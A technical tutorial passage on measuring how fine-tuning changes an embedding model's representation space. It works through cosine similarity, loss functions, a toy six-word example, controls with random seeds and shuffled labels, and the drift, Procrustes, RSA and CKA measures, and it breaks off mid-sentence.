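# Comparing an embedding model before and after fine-tuning: what changes in the representation space and how to measure it

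## What embeddings are and what fine-tuning does to them

An embedding is a vector (a list of numbers) that a machine-learning model assigns to a word, sentence or document. Texts with similar meanings get vectors that lie close together, so the distance between two vectors roughly measures how much the texts differ in meaning. Search engines, recommendation systems and text classifiers depend on this.

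People often take a general embedding model, which has to serve many purposes, and train it further on examples of a single task, such as sorting reviews into favourable and unfavourable. This further training is called fine-tuning. The original model is the base model, and the result is the fine-tuned model. Fine-tuning changes the distances between vectors. Some of these changes are intended, but others are side effects that the person who ran the training may never notice.

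### From words and texts to vectors

The simplest embedding model is a lookup table that gives each word in its vocabulary one vector, often 300 numbers long. The vector doesn't change with context, so "bank" has the same one whether the sentence is about rivers or money. GloVe and fastText, two popular collections of word vectors from the 2010s, work this way.

No table could list every possible text, so current models compute a text's vector instead. They split the text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and look up a starting vector for each. These vectors then pass through the layers of a transformer, the type of neural network behind modern language models. Each layer updates every token's vector with information from other tokens, so "bank" ends up with a different vector in each sentence. Finally, the model reduces the token vectors to a single vector for the whole text, a step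 called pooling.

Mean pooling averages all the token vectors, while last-token pooling keeps only the final one. Which suits a model better depends largely on whether the model is causal or bidirectional. In a causal model, each token's vector can draw only on that token and the ones before it. *Small Heads, Strong Decisions* (2026) points out that the last token's vector is therefore the only one based on the whole input. Averaging would mix in many vectors based on only the beginning of the text. In a bidirectional model, every token's vector can draw on the whole text, so averaging makes more sense.

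The usual measure of closeness is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two vectors:

$$\cos(\mathbf{u},\mathbf{v})=\frac{\mathbf{u}\cdot\mathbf{v}}{\|\mathbf{u}\|\,\|\mathbf{v}\|}$$

The numerator multiplies the vectors entry by entry and adds up the results, and the denominator divides out their lengths. The value is 1 when the vectors point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions. Cosine distance is 1 minus this value. The nearest neighbours of an item are the *k* other items in a fixed collection with the highest cosine similarity to it. Adding items to the collection can change these neighbours even if no vector has moved.

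### General embedding models in late 2026

Most current embedding models are converted language models. *EmbeddingGemma 2* (Schechter Vera, Dua and colleagues, 2026) describes a typical conversion at Google. The team took Gemma 4, which generates text, removed the restriction that each token can draw only on earlier ones (causal attention), and added mean pooling and a final layer that sets the length of the vector. The result also embeds images, audio and video, but its text part has only 271 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network, also called weights). Google's larger model, described in *Gemini Embedding 2* (Shanbhogue, Li and colleagues, 2026), follows much the same plan. Alibaba's *Qwen3 Embedding* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) kept causal attention and used last-token pooling. The last two rows below come from the model list in *Beyond the Final Embedding* (2026).

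| Model | Numbers per vector | Pooling |
| --- | --- | --- |
| EmbeddingGemma 2 | 768 | mean |
| Gemini Embedding 2 | 3,072 | mean |
| Qwen3 Embedding 0.6B / 4B / 8B | 1,024 / 2,560 / 4,096 | last token |
| Llama-Embed-Nemotron-8B | 4,096 | mean |
| Jina-Embeddings-v5-text-nano | 768 | last token |

A newer embedding model is not necessarily better. On the multilingual part of MTEB, the standard benchmark for text embeddings, the largest Qwen3 embedding model scored 70.6 in June 2025, while Gemini Embedding 2 scored 69.9 in May 2026. EmbeddingGemma 2, which has about a thirtieth as many parameters as that Qwen3 model, scored 61.4. Embedding models also remain useful for classifying text, even though general language models can do it too. *The Embedder's Dilemma* (2026) ranked 36 models of both kinds. Language models led on retrieval, but the language model with the best overall score ranked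 below ten embedding models on classification.

These models learn mostly from pairs of texts that belong together, such as a question and its answer. Zhang and colleagues had a language model write about 150 million such pairs, trained their embedding model on them, and then trained it again on a cleaner set of about 12 million. *Giga-Embeddings* (2026) uses three stages, the last of which adds classification and clustering. EmbeddingGemma 2 was trained mostly to reproduce the vectors of Gemini Embedding 2, then trained on pairs in its final stage. Developers also call these late stages "fine-tuning", but in a before-and-after comparison the base model is the general model as released, after all these stages.

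The text pairs used to train an embedding model determine what closeness means in it. If the pairs match queries with pages that answer them, a query lies near the page that answers it, and whether that page's tone is pleased or angry may hardly affect the distance.

### Why sentiment is a revealing case

Sentiment analysis, the task of telling favourable from unfavourable text, needs a distinction that general embeddings tend to blur. Word vectors rest on the distributional hypothesis, which the survey *Sentiment Analysis* (2020) describes as the idea that words close in meaning occur in similar contexts. But opposites also occur in similar contexts. "Bad" fits in almost any sentence where "good" does, so a model that learns from context alone gives them nearly the same vector. Tang, Wei and colleagues (2014), in *Learning Sentiment-Specific Word Embedding for Twitter Sentiment Classification*,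 noted that this is fine for tagging parts of speech, where the two words behave alike, but a disaster for sentiment analysis.

The effect shows up in lists of nearest neighbours. In *Counter-fitting Word Vectors to Linguistic Constraints*, Mrkšić, Ó Séaghdha and colleagues (2016) listed the five nearest neighbours of "expensive" among GloVe vectors: "pricey", "cheaper", "costly", "overpriced" and "inexpensive". Two of these, "cheaper" and "inexpensive", are opposite in meaning to "expensive". Tang and colleagues measured the effect more systematically. For each of 3,978 opinion words, they took the 100 nearest other opinion words and counted how many had the same polarity. With word2vec, another popular method of the time, 66% did. They put chance at 50%, but their list held twice as many negative words as positive ones, so neighbours drawn at random would have agreed about 55% of the time.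 The vectors therefore carried some sentiment, but not much.

Those figures are for old models, and current ones may not be as bad. The evidence is mixed. *Finding Meaning in Embeddings* (2026) compared sentences with negated copies and with "fuzzed" copies, and found that fastText put the negated copy closer to the original, while at least one other model separated the two cleanly. *Focus On Facts* (Adeola, 2026) ran a harder test, giving a small recent embedding model a passage, a long faithful rewrite, and a near-copy with one fact altered, such as magnesium changed to beryllium. The base model put the altered copy closer in 99.58% of 8,327 cases. This test concerns facts rather than sentiment, and the rewrites were on average five times as long as the originals, which biases the test against the model. Still, shared wording and context can evidently outweigh a single word that changes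 the meaning.

Researchers worked on the problem long before today's models. The 2020 survey divides their methods into those that train new vectors with an extra objective and those that adjust finished ones. Tang and colleagues took the first approach, using ten million tweets, half with happy emoticons and half with sad ones, to train each word's vector to predict both its context and the emoticon's polarity. Agreement among neighbours rose to 77%. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2017) adjusted finished vectors in *Refining Word Embeddings for Sentiment Analysis*, as did Mrkšić and colleagues, whose counter-fitting method took under two minutes on a laptop. Counter-fitting pushes listed antonyms apart until they are at least at right angles, pulls listed synonyms together, and penalises separating words that used to be neighbours. Afterwards, "cheaper" and "inexpensive" were no longer among the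 five nearest neighbours of "expensive".

Counter-fitting also had a useful side effect on word pairs outside its lists. Of eight badly misjudged pairs that it corrected, five appeared in neither the synonym list nor the antonym list.

### Two losses and what they reward

People currently make the repair through ordinary training. They choose a loss, a formula that turns the model's errors into a single number, and training adjusts the weights step by step to reduce that number. Two losses are common for sentiment.

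One is to put a classifier head on top of the embedding. The head is a small extra layer with a weight vector $\mathbf{w}_k$ and a constant $b_k$ for each label $k$. It turns an embedding $\mathbf{h}$ into a probability for each label, and the cross-entropy loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that it gave to the correct label $y$:

$$p_k=\frac{\exp(\mathbf{w}_k\cdot\mathbf{h}+b_k)}{\sum_j \exp(\mathbf{w}_j\cdot\mathbf{h}+b_j)},\qquad L=-\log p_y$$

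If the head gives the right label a probability of 0.5 the loss is 0.69; at 0.99 it is 0.01. A line of calculus shows what this does to the embedding. With two labels, the change in $\mathbf{h}$ that lowers the loss fastest for a positive item is

$$(1-p_{+})(\mathbf{w}_{+}-\mathbf{w}_{-})$$

and for a negative item it is the reverse direction, scaled by $1-p_{-}$. Every positive item gets a push the same way, and the push fades as the head becomes sure of its answer. Nothing in the formula compares one item with another. Two positive reviews, one of a film and one of a toaster, need not come any closer together so long as both end up on the correct side. Differences at right angles to $\mathbf{w}_{+}-\mathbf{w}_{-}$ have no effect on the loss, so the training neither protects nor attacks them directly.

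The head can be discarded after training. Zhu, Duan and Li (2026), in *Do LLM Embedding Spaces Recover Expert Structure?*, fine-tuned two Qwen3 models to identify which of 28 Reddit communities a post came from, then discarded the head and studied the embeddings. Comparing embeddings before and after fine-tuning only makes sense if training also updates the encoder, because training the head alone leaves the embeddings unchanged.

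The other choice is a contrastive loss, which works on the similarities themselves. Each example has an anchor $a$, a positive $p$ that should lie near it, and a set of negatives that should not. Adeola's version is the common form:

$$L=-\log\frac{\exp(s(a,p)/\tau)}{\sum_{c\in C}\exp(s(a,c)/\tau)}$$

Here $s$ is cosine similarity and $C$ contains the positive and all the negatives. The loss falls when the anchor's similarity to the positive rises relative to its similarity to the negatives, so training pulls the chosen pair together and pushes the negatives away. The temperature $\tau$ sets how sharply the loss responds to differences in similarity. Adeola used 0.05, at which a cosine similarity higher by 0.1 multiplies a candidate's weight in the sum by about 7. Most of the pushing therefore falls on the few negatives closest to the anchor. Trainers often supply such "hard" negatives on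 purpose, such as Adeola's altered copies. After fine-tuning on these, the faithful rewrite came out closer in 29.37% of cases, up from 0.42%, which is a large gain but still a failure in most cases.

To save work, contrastive training usually treats the other items in a batch as negatives. With sentiment labels, many of those items belong to the anchor's own class, and *Bagging-Based Model Merging for Robust General Text Embeddings* (2026) warns that this can mislead the model. If two labels are equally common, about half of the negatives would be false. The *Giga-Embeddings* recipe stops using in-batch negatives after its first stage, and Shanbhogue and colleagues mask any that duplicate the correct answer. Without such a step, the fine-tuned model will learn to push favourable reviews away from each other, which will look puzzling in any later comparison.

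### Which weights change

Full fine-tuning can change every weight in the model. All texts pass through the same layers of a transformer, so training on film reviews can change the embedding of a tax form. The effects are fairly local in a lookup table, where a word that never occurs in the training data normally keeps its old vector.

A low-rank adapter (LoRA is the usual name) leaves the original weights frozen and learns a small correction to some of them. Where a layer multiplies its input by a matrix $W$, the adapted layer uses

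$$W' = W + BA$$

with $B$ a tall thin matrix and $A$ a short wide one. Their shared narrow side, the rank $r$, is often 8 or 16. For a matrix of 1,024 by 1,024 the full version has about a million numbers to train, and an adapter of rank 8 has 16,384, or 1.6% as many. This saves memory, and it suits a comparison well because removing the adapter gives back the base model exactly.

The rank of the correction limits the variety of changes within a layer but not their size, so even a low-rank correction can change the embeddings a lot. At rank 1, the correction adds some multiple of one fixed vector to every output of the layer, and if that multiple is large, the embedding of every text moves.

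### Six words on a circle

A small invented example makes these effects easy to compute by hand. Each of six words has a two-dimensional vector of length 1, so it is a point on the unit circle. The word at angle $\theta$ has the vector $(\cos\theta,\sin\theta)$, and the cosine similarity of two words is the cosine of the angle between them.

| Word | Label | Base model | Fine-tuned model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
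| good | positive | 0° | 0° |
| great | positive | 40° | 8° |
| seven | positive | 120° | 20° |
| three | negative | 127° | 150° |
| bad | negative | 10° | 160° |
| awful | negative | 52° | 171° |

In the base model, words of the same kind form pairs. "Good" is close to "bad", "great" is close to "awful", and the numbers "seven" and "three" are close to each other but some distance from the other words. Fine-tuning for sentiment separates all three pairs. The positive words now lie within 20° of each other and the negative words within 21°, with a gap of 130° between the two groups. The similarity between "good" and "bad" has fallen from 0.985 to −0.940, as intended. "Seven" is now grouped with the positive words and "three" with the negative ones, as if both were ratings out of ten. Boggust, Carter and Satyanarayan (2022) used *Embedding Comparator* to find a similar change in word vectors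 fine-tuned on film reviews.

The contrastive loss measures the intended part of the change. Suppose "good" is the anchor, "great" the positive and "bad" the only negative, with $\tau$ at 0.05. In the base model, "good" has a similarity of 0.766 to "great" and 0.985 to "bad", so the negative is closer than the positive and the loss is 4.39. In the fine-tuned model the similarities are 0.990 and −0.940, and the loss is practically zero. The loss would already be below 0.02 if the similarity to "great" were just 0.2 higher than the similarity to "bad", so in a real training run, moving "bad" this far from "good" would have done little more to reduce the loss on this triple.

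The circle also exaggerates in another way. With only two dimensions, a word that moves away from one neighbour soon ends up close to another. A real model has hundreds of dimensions, so "good" and "bad" can in principle move apart on sentiment while staying close in everything else they share.

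## Setting up a fair comparison

If two models produce different vectors for the same texts, you can learn very little from that alone about the effect of the fine-tuning task. The vectors may differ because one script put an instruction before each text and the other didn't, or because any training would have moved them about as much. Ruling out these explanations takes some preparation before measuring, mostly choosing the texts, encoding them identically and training a few extra models as controls.

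### Choosing the texts

The comparison set is the fixed list of words or texts that both models embed. For a model fine-tuned on film reviews, it should contain film reviews, preferably ones that the training didn't use. It also needs texts from other domains, because otherwise a change specific to reviews would look the same as a change that affects all texts.

The effect of fine-tuning can differ greatly between domains. In *What Happens To BERT Embeddings During Fine-tuning?*, Merchant, Rahimtoroghi and colleagues (2020) fine-tuned BERT, an early transformer, on three language tasks. They used representational similarity analysis (RSA), which measures how well the similarities between pairs of items in one model match those in the other. For the two tasks on which they compared domains, the embeddings of texts from the task's own domain changed much more than those of Wikipedia sentences.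 *Less is More* (2025) reports an even sharper contrast for RoBERTa, a close relative of BERT, after further training on a set of dialogues. It measured local intrinsic dimension, the number of directions in which the points around a given point vary. The average shifted by 1.19 standard deviations on held-out dialogues, but by only 0.08 on Reddit comments and 0.10 on Wikipedia. So training on film reviews can change the embedding of a tax form, but it may not change it much. However, both models are small and old, and an average can hide a few texts whose embeddings moved a long way.

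Wikipedia is also an easy control for a sentiment model, since little of it resembles a review. A harder test uses items that are close to the task's material but that fine-tuning should not affect, such as numbers, names, product manuals, and medical reports in which "positive" is bad news. In the six-word example, "seven" and "three" are controls of this kind, and without them the fine-tuned circle would look like a complete success.

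The groups should have similar text lengths, or an apparent difference between domains may only reflect text length. Very long texts are a separate problem because they may exceed the model's input limit. Luisto, Petäinen and colleagues (2026), in *Continued Pretraining of FinBERT on Finnish Histopathological Reports*, used a Finnish BERT that accepts at most 512 tokens. The median length in one of their two collections of legal texts was 1,213 tokens, so the comparison covered less than half of a typical text. Duplicates should also be removed, because a text and its copy remain nearest neighbours however the model is trained.

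A few hundred items per group is usually enough for averages. If a measure varies between items with a standard deviation of 0.25, the standard error of its average is 0.025 with 100 items and 0.0125 with 400. Du and Nguyen (2023), in *Measuring the Instability of Fine-Tuning*, recomputed their measures on random halves of test sets that held between 139 and 522 texts, and the results barely changed. With random tenths they varied more, but were still mostly consistent. Lists of neighbours need a larger set. Among 50 items, an item's ten nearest neighbours are a fifth of everything else, so even two unrelated models would share about 20% of them, whereas among 1,000 items they would share 1%. (Checking results by hand needs a count of its own, which depends on how rare the changes are.)

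Comparing pairs of tokens provides less independent data than the number of pairs suggests. Merchant and colleagues compared 5,000 tokens at a time, which gives about 12.5 million pairs, but the pairs are far from independent because each token appears in 4,999 of them.

### Encoding them in the same way

Both models must then embed every text under the same settings. Drift is the distance between a text's vector in the base model and its vector in the fine-tuned model, and a mismatch in any setting can produce it even without training.

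Fine-tuning normally leaves the tokeniser, which splits text into tokens, unchanged, so each token's vector in one model has an exact counterpart in the other. Differences in the tokeniser's settings cause more problems. For example, if the fine-tuned model's saved settings cut texts off at 128 tokens and the base model's at 512, the different cutoffs will shift the embeddings of long texts but not short ones, and it will look as though the training mainly affected long texts.

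Instructions are a worse trap. Many current embedding models expect a line before the text that describes the task. Suppose a script adds this line for the fine-tuned model only, and the model uses mean pooling. Let $\mathbf{t}$ be the average of the text's own token vectors and $\mathbf{p}$ the average of the instruction's. If the two are equally many tokens long, the pooled vector is $(\mathbf{t}+\mathbf{p})/2$. Now take two unrelated texts whose averages $\mathbf{t}_1$ and $\mathbf{t}_2$ are at right angles to each other and to $\mathbf{p}$, all of length 1. Without the instruction their similarity is 0. With it, the similarity is

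$$\frac{(\mathbf{t}_1+\mathbf{p})\cdot(\mathbf{t}_2+\mathbf{p})}{\|\mathbf{t}_1+\mathbf{p}\|\,\|\mathbf{t}_2+\mathbf{p}\|}=\frac{1}{\sqrt{2}\,\sqrt{2}}=0.5$$

The vectors for all the texts are now more alike, especially for short texts, where the instruction makes up more of what the model averages. An analyst could easily report that fine-tuning had squeezed the vectors into a narrow cone, even though no weights had changed. This calculation is simplified, because a real instruction also changes the text's own token vectors, and some models leave the instruction out of the average. Direct measurements are scarce, and *Beyond Learning on Molecules by Weakly Supervising on Molecules* (2026) probably comes closest. It studies a chemical language model that reads a task description along with each molecule. Embeddings made with the correct description differed from those made with a randomly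 chosen one.

Pooling mismatches arise naturally because people who add a classifier head often feed it a single token's vector, even when the base model was built for mean pooling. If a text has two token vectors, at 0° and 90° on the unit circle, mean pooling puts the text at 45° and last-token pooling puts it at 90°, a cosine distance of 0.29. If the two models suit different kinds of pooling, the best option is to run the comparison twice, once with each kind, and trust only the findings that appear both times.

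The comparison also has to use the same layer in both models, because fine-tuning changes some layers far more than others. In experiments by Merchant and colleagues, the layers near the input hardly changed, while the output layer was especially sensitive to the form of the task. Some layers may also have to be left out. Luisto and colleagues represented each text by the marker token that BERT models put in front of it. They had to exclude the input layer because the marker has the same vector there whatever text follows, which makes the similarity scores degenerate.

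Normalisation usually means scaling every vector to length 1. If only one model's vectors are normalised, Euclidean distances between the models become meaningless. For example, two vectors that point the same way but have lengths 1 and 12 are 11 apart, even though their cosine distance is zero. Normalising both models' vectors avoids this but can discard information. *ReSi* (Klabunde, Wald and colleagues, 2024) tested 24 measures of similarity between models. Two of these rotate one model's vectors to match the other's as closely as possible and measure the remaining gap. They differ only in whether they first remove the overall scale. Both were scored on how well they distinguished BERT models trained on film-review sentiment labels that had been randomised to different degrees. The version that kept the scale scored 0.86 and the other 0.49, where 1 is a perfect score.

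### Control runs

The simplest control is to embed the comparison set twice with the base model. Any difference beyond rounding error is a fault, usually caused by dropout, which switches off random parts of a network during training and should be inactive afterwards. *SALMAN* (2025) reports that when the same input was encoded repeatedly without fixing the random seed (the number that starts the random number generator), BERT's token vectors on one dataset had a cosine similarity of only 0.23 between runs. The similarity for a pooled vector stayed at 0.99 or 1.00, so pooling can hide the problem. With the seed fixed and dropout off, the pooled vectors matched exactly.

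The base model's weights should also go through the fine-tuned model's script, because running the same script twice can't reveal a mismatch between the two models' scripts. With a low-rank adapter, this means switching the adapter off. If the output equals the stored base vectors, the instruction, pooling, layer and normalisation all match.

The next control is to repeat the fine-tuning with different seeds. The seed determines the order of the training texts, which units dropout switches off, and the starting values of any new weights, such as those of the classifier head. None of these relate to sentiment. If "seven" also ends up among the positive words with four more seeds, the model has probably learned something from the data, perhaps that reviews contain ratings. If it ends up among the negative words half the time, the direction in which the number words moved was an accident of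 the seed.

But a change can recur with every seed and still not be about sentiment, since every run trained on film reviews for the same number of steps. This is what shuffled labels are for. The control keeps the texts, the number of steps and the share of each label, but assigns the labels at random. Whatever still changes comes from training on film reviews as such. With a contrastive loss the shuffling has to happen before the training pairs are formed from the labels. The labels used later for measurement stay correct. (Shuffling which vector belongs to which item is a different control, for judging overall similarity scores.)

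The run with shuffled labels should stop at the same training step as the real one. With random labels, no checkpoint is really better than another, so keeping the one that scores best on held-out data, as people often do, might select one from the first few minutes of training.

The weights may well move further in the shuffled run than in the real one, because with random labels a classifier head's predictions stay uncertain for longer, which keeps the gradients large. A safer comparison than total drift is a quantity that learning sentiment should change and random labels shouldn't, such as the distance between the embeddings of favourable and unfavourable reviews.

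The choice of measure matters a lot here. In Klabunde and colleagues' test on film-review sentiment, with five models per group, the average cosine similarity after aligning the two models scored 0.99. Centred kernel alignment (CKA), which compares two models' matrices of pairwise similarities, scored 0.59, RSA 0.48 and a measure of shared neighbours 0.35. These low scores don't show that the measures are useless, because models trained on random labels may not resemble each other much, which would make the test harder to pass. But someone relying on shared neighbours alone could easily miss the difference between a model that had learned sentiment and one trained on random labels.

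### How much changes with the seed alone

Word vectors vary a lot between training runs, even on the same text. In *Factors Influencing the Surprising Instability of Word Embeddings*, Wendlandt, Kummerfeld and Mihalcea (2018) trained word2vec and GloVe five times per setting, along with a third method that has no random component. For 2,521 words across seven collections of text, they counted how many of a word's ten nearest neighbours two runs shared. This is neighbourhood overlap, which they called stability. For "international", three word2vec models trained on the same *New York Times* arts articles shared an average of four out of ten neighbours per pair. Only "metropolitan" and "national" appeared in all three lists.

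Some kinds of word were much less stable than others. Averaged over all pairings of method and text collection, numerals kept 47% of their neighbours, nouns 30% and punctuation marks 22%. So each group in the comparison set needs its own control figures. Words with unstable neighbours also moved further when the researchers then trained a part-of-speech tagger that could adjust the vectors. A large drift may therefore mean that the word's position was never well determined.

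*Evaluating the Stability of Embedding-based Word Similarities* (Antoniak and Mimno, 2018) separates the sources of this variation. Antoniak and Mimno used four methods and six collections, including court opinions and Reddit posts. They trained 50 models in each of three settings: with the documents in a fixed order, in shuffled order, or sampled at random with replacement, so that some documents dropped out and others appeared more than once. Shuffling added little to the methods' existing variation, but resampling added much more. In seven resampled runs on opinions from one appeals court, no word was among the ten nearest neighbours of "pregnancy" every time. The neighbours in one run suggested abortion and viability, while those in another suggested prisons and family visits. Antoniak and Mimno recommend averaging over resampled runs and found that about 20 are enough. In fine-tuning,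 resampling the training reviews likewise shows how far a result depends on particular reviews.

These models all started from scratch. Fine-tuning runs start from the same base weights, so they should differ less, but they still differ. Du and Nguyen fine-tuned BERT-large with ten seeds on RTE, a small dataset about whether one sentence follows from another. Accuracy averaged 71.3% with a standard deviation of only 1.8 points, but two of these models gave different answers on 13.8% of the test items. On SST-2, a sentiment dataset with 67,000 training examples, the disagreement was 4.5% with 20 seeds.

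They also found that low variation between seeds can be a sign of failed training. At a higher learning rate, between 9 and 13 of every 20 runs failed to learn the task, and the internal layers of the failed runs were more alike than those of the successful ones, apparently because the weights had hardly changed from their starting values. Anyone who compares seeds should check that each run learned the task.

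Merchant and colleagues scored how well BERT's vectors carried eight kinds of linguistic information before and after fine-tuning, and estimated that changing the random seed alone moves these scores by about 0.7 points. Fine-tuning to judge whether one sentence follows from another changed six of the eight scores by less than that, so those changes could be noise. Fine-tuning on grammatical parsing raised the score for identifying phrases by 4.35 points, which is clearly more than noise.

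There is little evidence of this kind for current embedding models, and nearly all of it concerns benchmark scores. *AfriMTEB and AfriE5* (2025) trained an embedding model for African languages with three extra seeds, and the average scores all fell between 63.5 and 63.6. *Your Embedding Model is SMARTer Than You Think* (2026) retrained adapters for two Qwen3 models that embed both text and images, and the averages moved by 0.09 and 0.06 points. Component scores can change more than the average. For the smaller model, one of the four rose by 0.32 while the other three fell. As the RTE results show, models with similar scores can still disagree about many individual texts.

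*Reference-Based Bias Detection in LLMs via Relative Representations of Hidden States* (2026) does examine the model's internal representations. Its measure of how fine-tuning shifts bias towards social groups had a standard deviation of only 0.003 across three seeds. But that is a summary measure designed to be robust, and the result comes from Llama, a general language model. It is still an open question how many of a text's nearest neighbours would stay the same if, say, a Qwen3 embedding model were fine-tuned with a different seed, so anyone who needs the figure will have to train the control runs.

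### Reporting the change beyond the controls

In a hypothetical example of how the controls fit together, an item's *lean* is the absolute difference between its average similarity to favourable reviews and its average similarity to unfavourable ones. Fine-tuning for sentiment should increase the lean of film reviews but not of numbers. Because the lean can't be negative, random movement alone may also increase it, which is another reason to use controls.

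The table gives the average increase in lean over the base model, with standard deviations across five seeds in brackets. All the numbers are made up.

| Items | Base model, encoded again | Real labels | Shuffled labels | Excess |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Film reviews | 0.00 | 0.62 (0.03) | 0.10 (0.04) | 0.52 ± 0.05 |
| Product manuals | 0.00 | 0.14 (0.03) | 0.11 (0.04) | 0.03 ± 0.05 |
| Numbers | 0.00 | 0.12 (0.02) | 0.03 (0.02) | 0.09 ± 0.03 |

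The excess is the average with real labels minus the average with shuffled labels. Its standard error is

$$\sqrt{\frac{s_{\text{real}}^2}{n_{\text{real}}}+\frac{s_{\text{shuffled}}^2}{n_{\text{shuffled}}}}$$

where $s$ is the standard deviation across seeds and $n$ the number of runs. With five runs on each side, a 95% interval extends about 2.3 standard errors in each direction. With two runs on each side it would be 4.3, so a single extra seed is better than nothing but not by much.

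Fine-tuning on the real labels changed the embeddings of the manuals slightly more than those of the numbers. But nearly all of the change in the manuals also occurs with shuffled labels, and the remainder could easily be zero. The change in the numbers is mostly due to the sentiment labels, so the numbers deserve a closer look.

The intervals here show how much scores vary between training runs. Many papers instead resample the test items, which takes almost no compute but only shows how much the scores depend on the choice of items. *Generative Embedding Benchmark* (2026), for instance, computes intervals by resampling 900 test items, but it trains every decoder (the part that turns an embedding back into text) with the same seed. Its intervals therefore don't show how much the scores would change if the decoders were retrained with a different seed.

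A change that depends on the random seed is still real. If a company uses one fine-tuned model in its search engine, customers will get that model's neighbours, including any that a different seed would not have produced. The controls test claims about what caused a change.

### What to fix and record

It also helps to choose the main measure in advance. Luisto and colleagues looked for links between 91 features of their training runs and 129 measures of later performance, or 11,739 combinations, across just nine datasets. Some strong correlations were bound to turn up by chance, and they rightly present theirs as hypotheses. A comparison of two embedding models offers nearly as many opportunities to find something. Before looking at any results, it is worth writing down the following:

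- The comparison set: the exact texts in order, with the group and source of each, and whether any of them were in the training data.
- The exact version of the base model, and the training step at which the fine-tuned model was saved.
- Tokeniser, maximum length, and the instruction word for word (including "none").
- Pooling, layer, normalisation and number format, with dropout off.
- The largest difference found when the base weights go through the fine-tuned model's script. If it's more than rounding error, stop and fix it.
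- Every seed, including those of failed runs, with the held-out accuracy of each.
- How the labels were shuffled, and confirmation that the shuffled runs had the same number of steps.
- The main measure, and how large an excess over the controls would count as a finding.

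## Measuring how far the whole space has changed

Once both models have embedded the comparison set, every item has two vectors. Each of the five measures below summarizes the difference between the two sets of vectors as a single number, but they can lead to very different conclusions. In the six-word example, fine-tuning hardly changed the space by one measure, while by another the two models have almost nothing in common, because each measure leaves out something that another includes.

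In the formulas, $\mathbf{x}_i$ is item $i$'s vector in the base model and $\mathbf{y}_i$ is its vector in the fine-tuned model. There are $n$ items and $d$ numbers per vector, and every vector has length 1 unless noted otherwise.

### Drift

The most direct measure compares each item with itself. Mean drift is the average cosine distance between an item's two vectors:

$$D=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\bigl(1-\cos(\mathbf{x}_i,\mathbf{y}_i)\bigr)$$

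This measure is 0 if no vector has changed direction and about 1 if the new vectors are unrelated to the old ones. For the six words, it is 0.79.

| Word | Angle between old and new vector | Drift |
| --- | --- | --- |
| good | 0° | 0.00 |
| three | 23° | 0.08 |
| great | 32° | 0.15 |
| seven | 100° | 1.17 |
| awful | 119° | 1.48 |
| bad | 150° | 1.87 |

"Good" has a drift of zero, but its neighbors have changed completely. Its nearest word used to be "bad", 10° away, and is now "great", 8° away, with "bad" on the far side of the circle. "Three" also barely moved, but "seven" moved away from it. Sorting the words by drift to find which ones had changed would put "good" and "three" at the bottom of the list.

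The opposite can also happen. Rotating the whole fine-tuned circle by 90° raises the drift of "good" from 0 to 1, lowers that of "seven" from 1.17 to 0.02, and raises the mean to 1.04. But the angle between any two words does not change, so every search and every list of neighbours gives the same result as before the rotation.

Drift between two models trained from scratch is meaningless because their axes are unrelated. Fine-tuning starts from the base model's weights, so the axes line up at first and drift is informative. However, the usual losses don't keep the axes fixed. A contrastive loss depends only on the angles between vectors, and a classifier head can rotate along with the embeddings. Some of the measured drift may therefore be a rotation that leaves the angles between vectors unchanged.

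The mean also doesn't show how the drift is distributed. A value of 0.1 could come from every text moving a little or from a tenth of them moving a long way, so it's worth reporting the median and the 95th percentile too, separately for each group of texts.

### Drift after the best rotation

One way to discount rotation is to undo it before measuring. Stack the vectors as the rows of two matrices, $X$ and $Y$, and look for the orthogonal matrix $Q$ (a rotation, possibly combined with a reflection) that brings the fine-tuned vectors as close as possible to the base vectors:

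$$Q^*=\arg\min_{Q}\|X-YQ\|_F^2$$

The subscript $F$ means that the squared differences are summed over all entries. This is the orthogonal Procrustes problem, and its exact solution comes from factoring $X^\top Y$ by singular value decomposition. If $X^\top Y=U\Sigma V^\top$, with $U$ and $V$ orthogonal, then $Q^*=VU^\top$. For vectors of length 1, the squared distance is twice the cosine distance, so $Q^*$ also gives the lowest mean drift of any rotation or reflection.

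For the six words, the best rotation is 11° clockwise. It lowers the mean drift only from 0.793 to 0.788, so almost none of the change was a rotation of the whole space. "Good" now has a drift of 0.02 because the alignment fits the six words as a group. If the fine-tuned circle is first turned by 90°, the procedure undoes the turn and gives 0.788 again.

Many people also subtract each model's average vector first (centring), which removes any shift that all the items share. Dividing out the overall scale is a separate choice, and it made the results worse in the test by Klabunde and colleagues described earlier.

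The method can badly underestimate drift when the comparison set is small. A rotation in 1,024 dimensions has 523,776 adjustable numbers, enough to align a small set of unrelated vectors. For two independent sets of 200 random 1,024-dimensional vectors, the mean drift is about 1 before the best rotation and only about 0.05 after it. Fitting $Q$ on one group of texts and measuring the drift on another avoids this problem, provided the first group has several times as many texts as dimensions.

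### RSA and CKA

The other approach is to drop the vectors and compare only the relations between items, which no rotation can alter. RSA lists the distances between all $n(n-1)/2$ pairs of items in each model and computes the rank correlation of the two lists. With $m$ pairs and no ties,

$$\text{RSA}=1-\frac{6\sum_{p}\delta_p^2}{m(m^2-1)}$$

where $\delta_p$ is the difference between pair $p$'s rank in the base model and its rank in the fine-tuned model. The score is 1 if the order is the same and −1 if it is reversed.

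The six words form 15 pairs. "Good" and "bad" are the second-closest pair in the base model and the thirteenth in the fine-tuned model, while "three" and "bad" go from thirteenth to second. The squared differences add up to 732, which gives an RSA of −0.31. Pairs that used to be close now tend to be far apart. (With only six words, chance alone could easily produce a score like this.)

RSA is unaffected by any change that preserves the order of the distances. If fine-tuning squeezed all the similarities from between 0 and 1 to between 0.8 and 1, RSA would still be 1, even though a search engine with a fixed similarity threshold would stop working. The result also depends on the type of correlation. Merchant and colleagues used the ordinary (Pearson) correlation between cosine similarities instead of a rank correlation. Pearson correlation would give −0.24 here.

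RSA also gives every pair of texts the same weight. A set of 1,000 texts has 499,500 pairs, and at most 10,000 of these (2%) pair a text with one of its ten nearest neighbours. The score therefore depends mostly on whether unrelated texts are still as dissimilar as they were before, which few users of an embedding model care about.

Linear CKA uses similarities instead of ranks. The matrix $K=XX^\top$ contains the similarity of every item to every other item in the base model, and $L=YY^\top$ does the same for the fine-tuned model. Centring turns them into $\bar K=HKH$ and $\bar L=HLH$, with $H=I-\frac1n\mathbf{1}\mathbf{1}^\top$, which has the same effect as subtracting the average vector beforehand. Then

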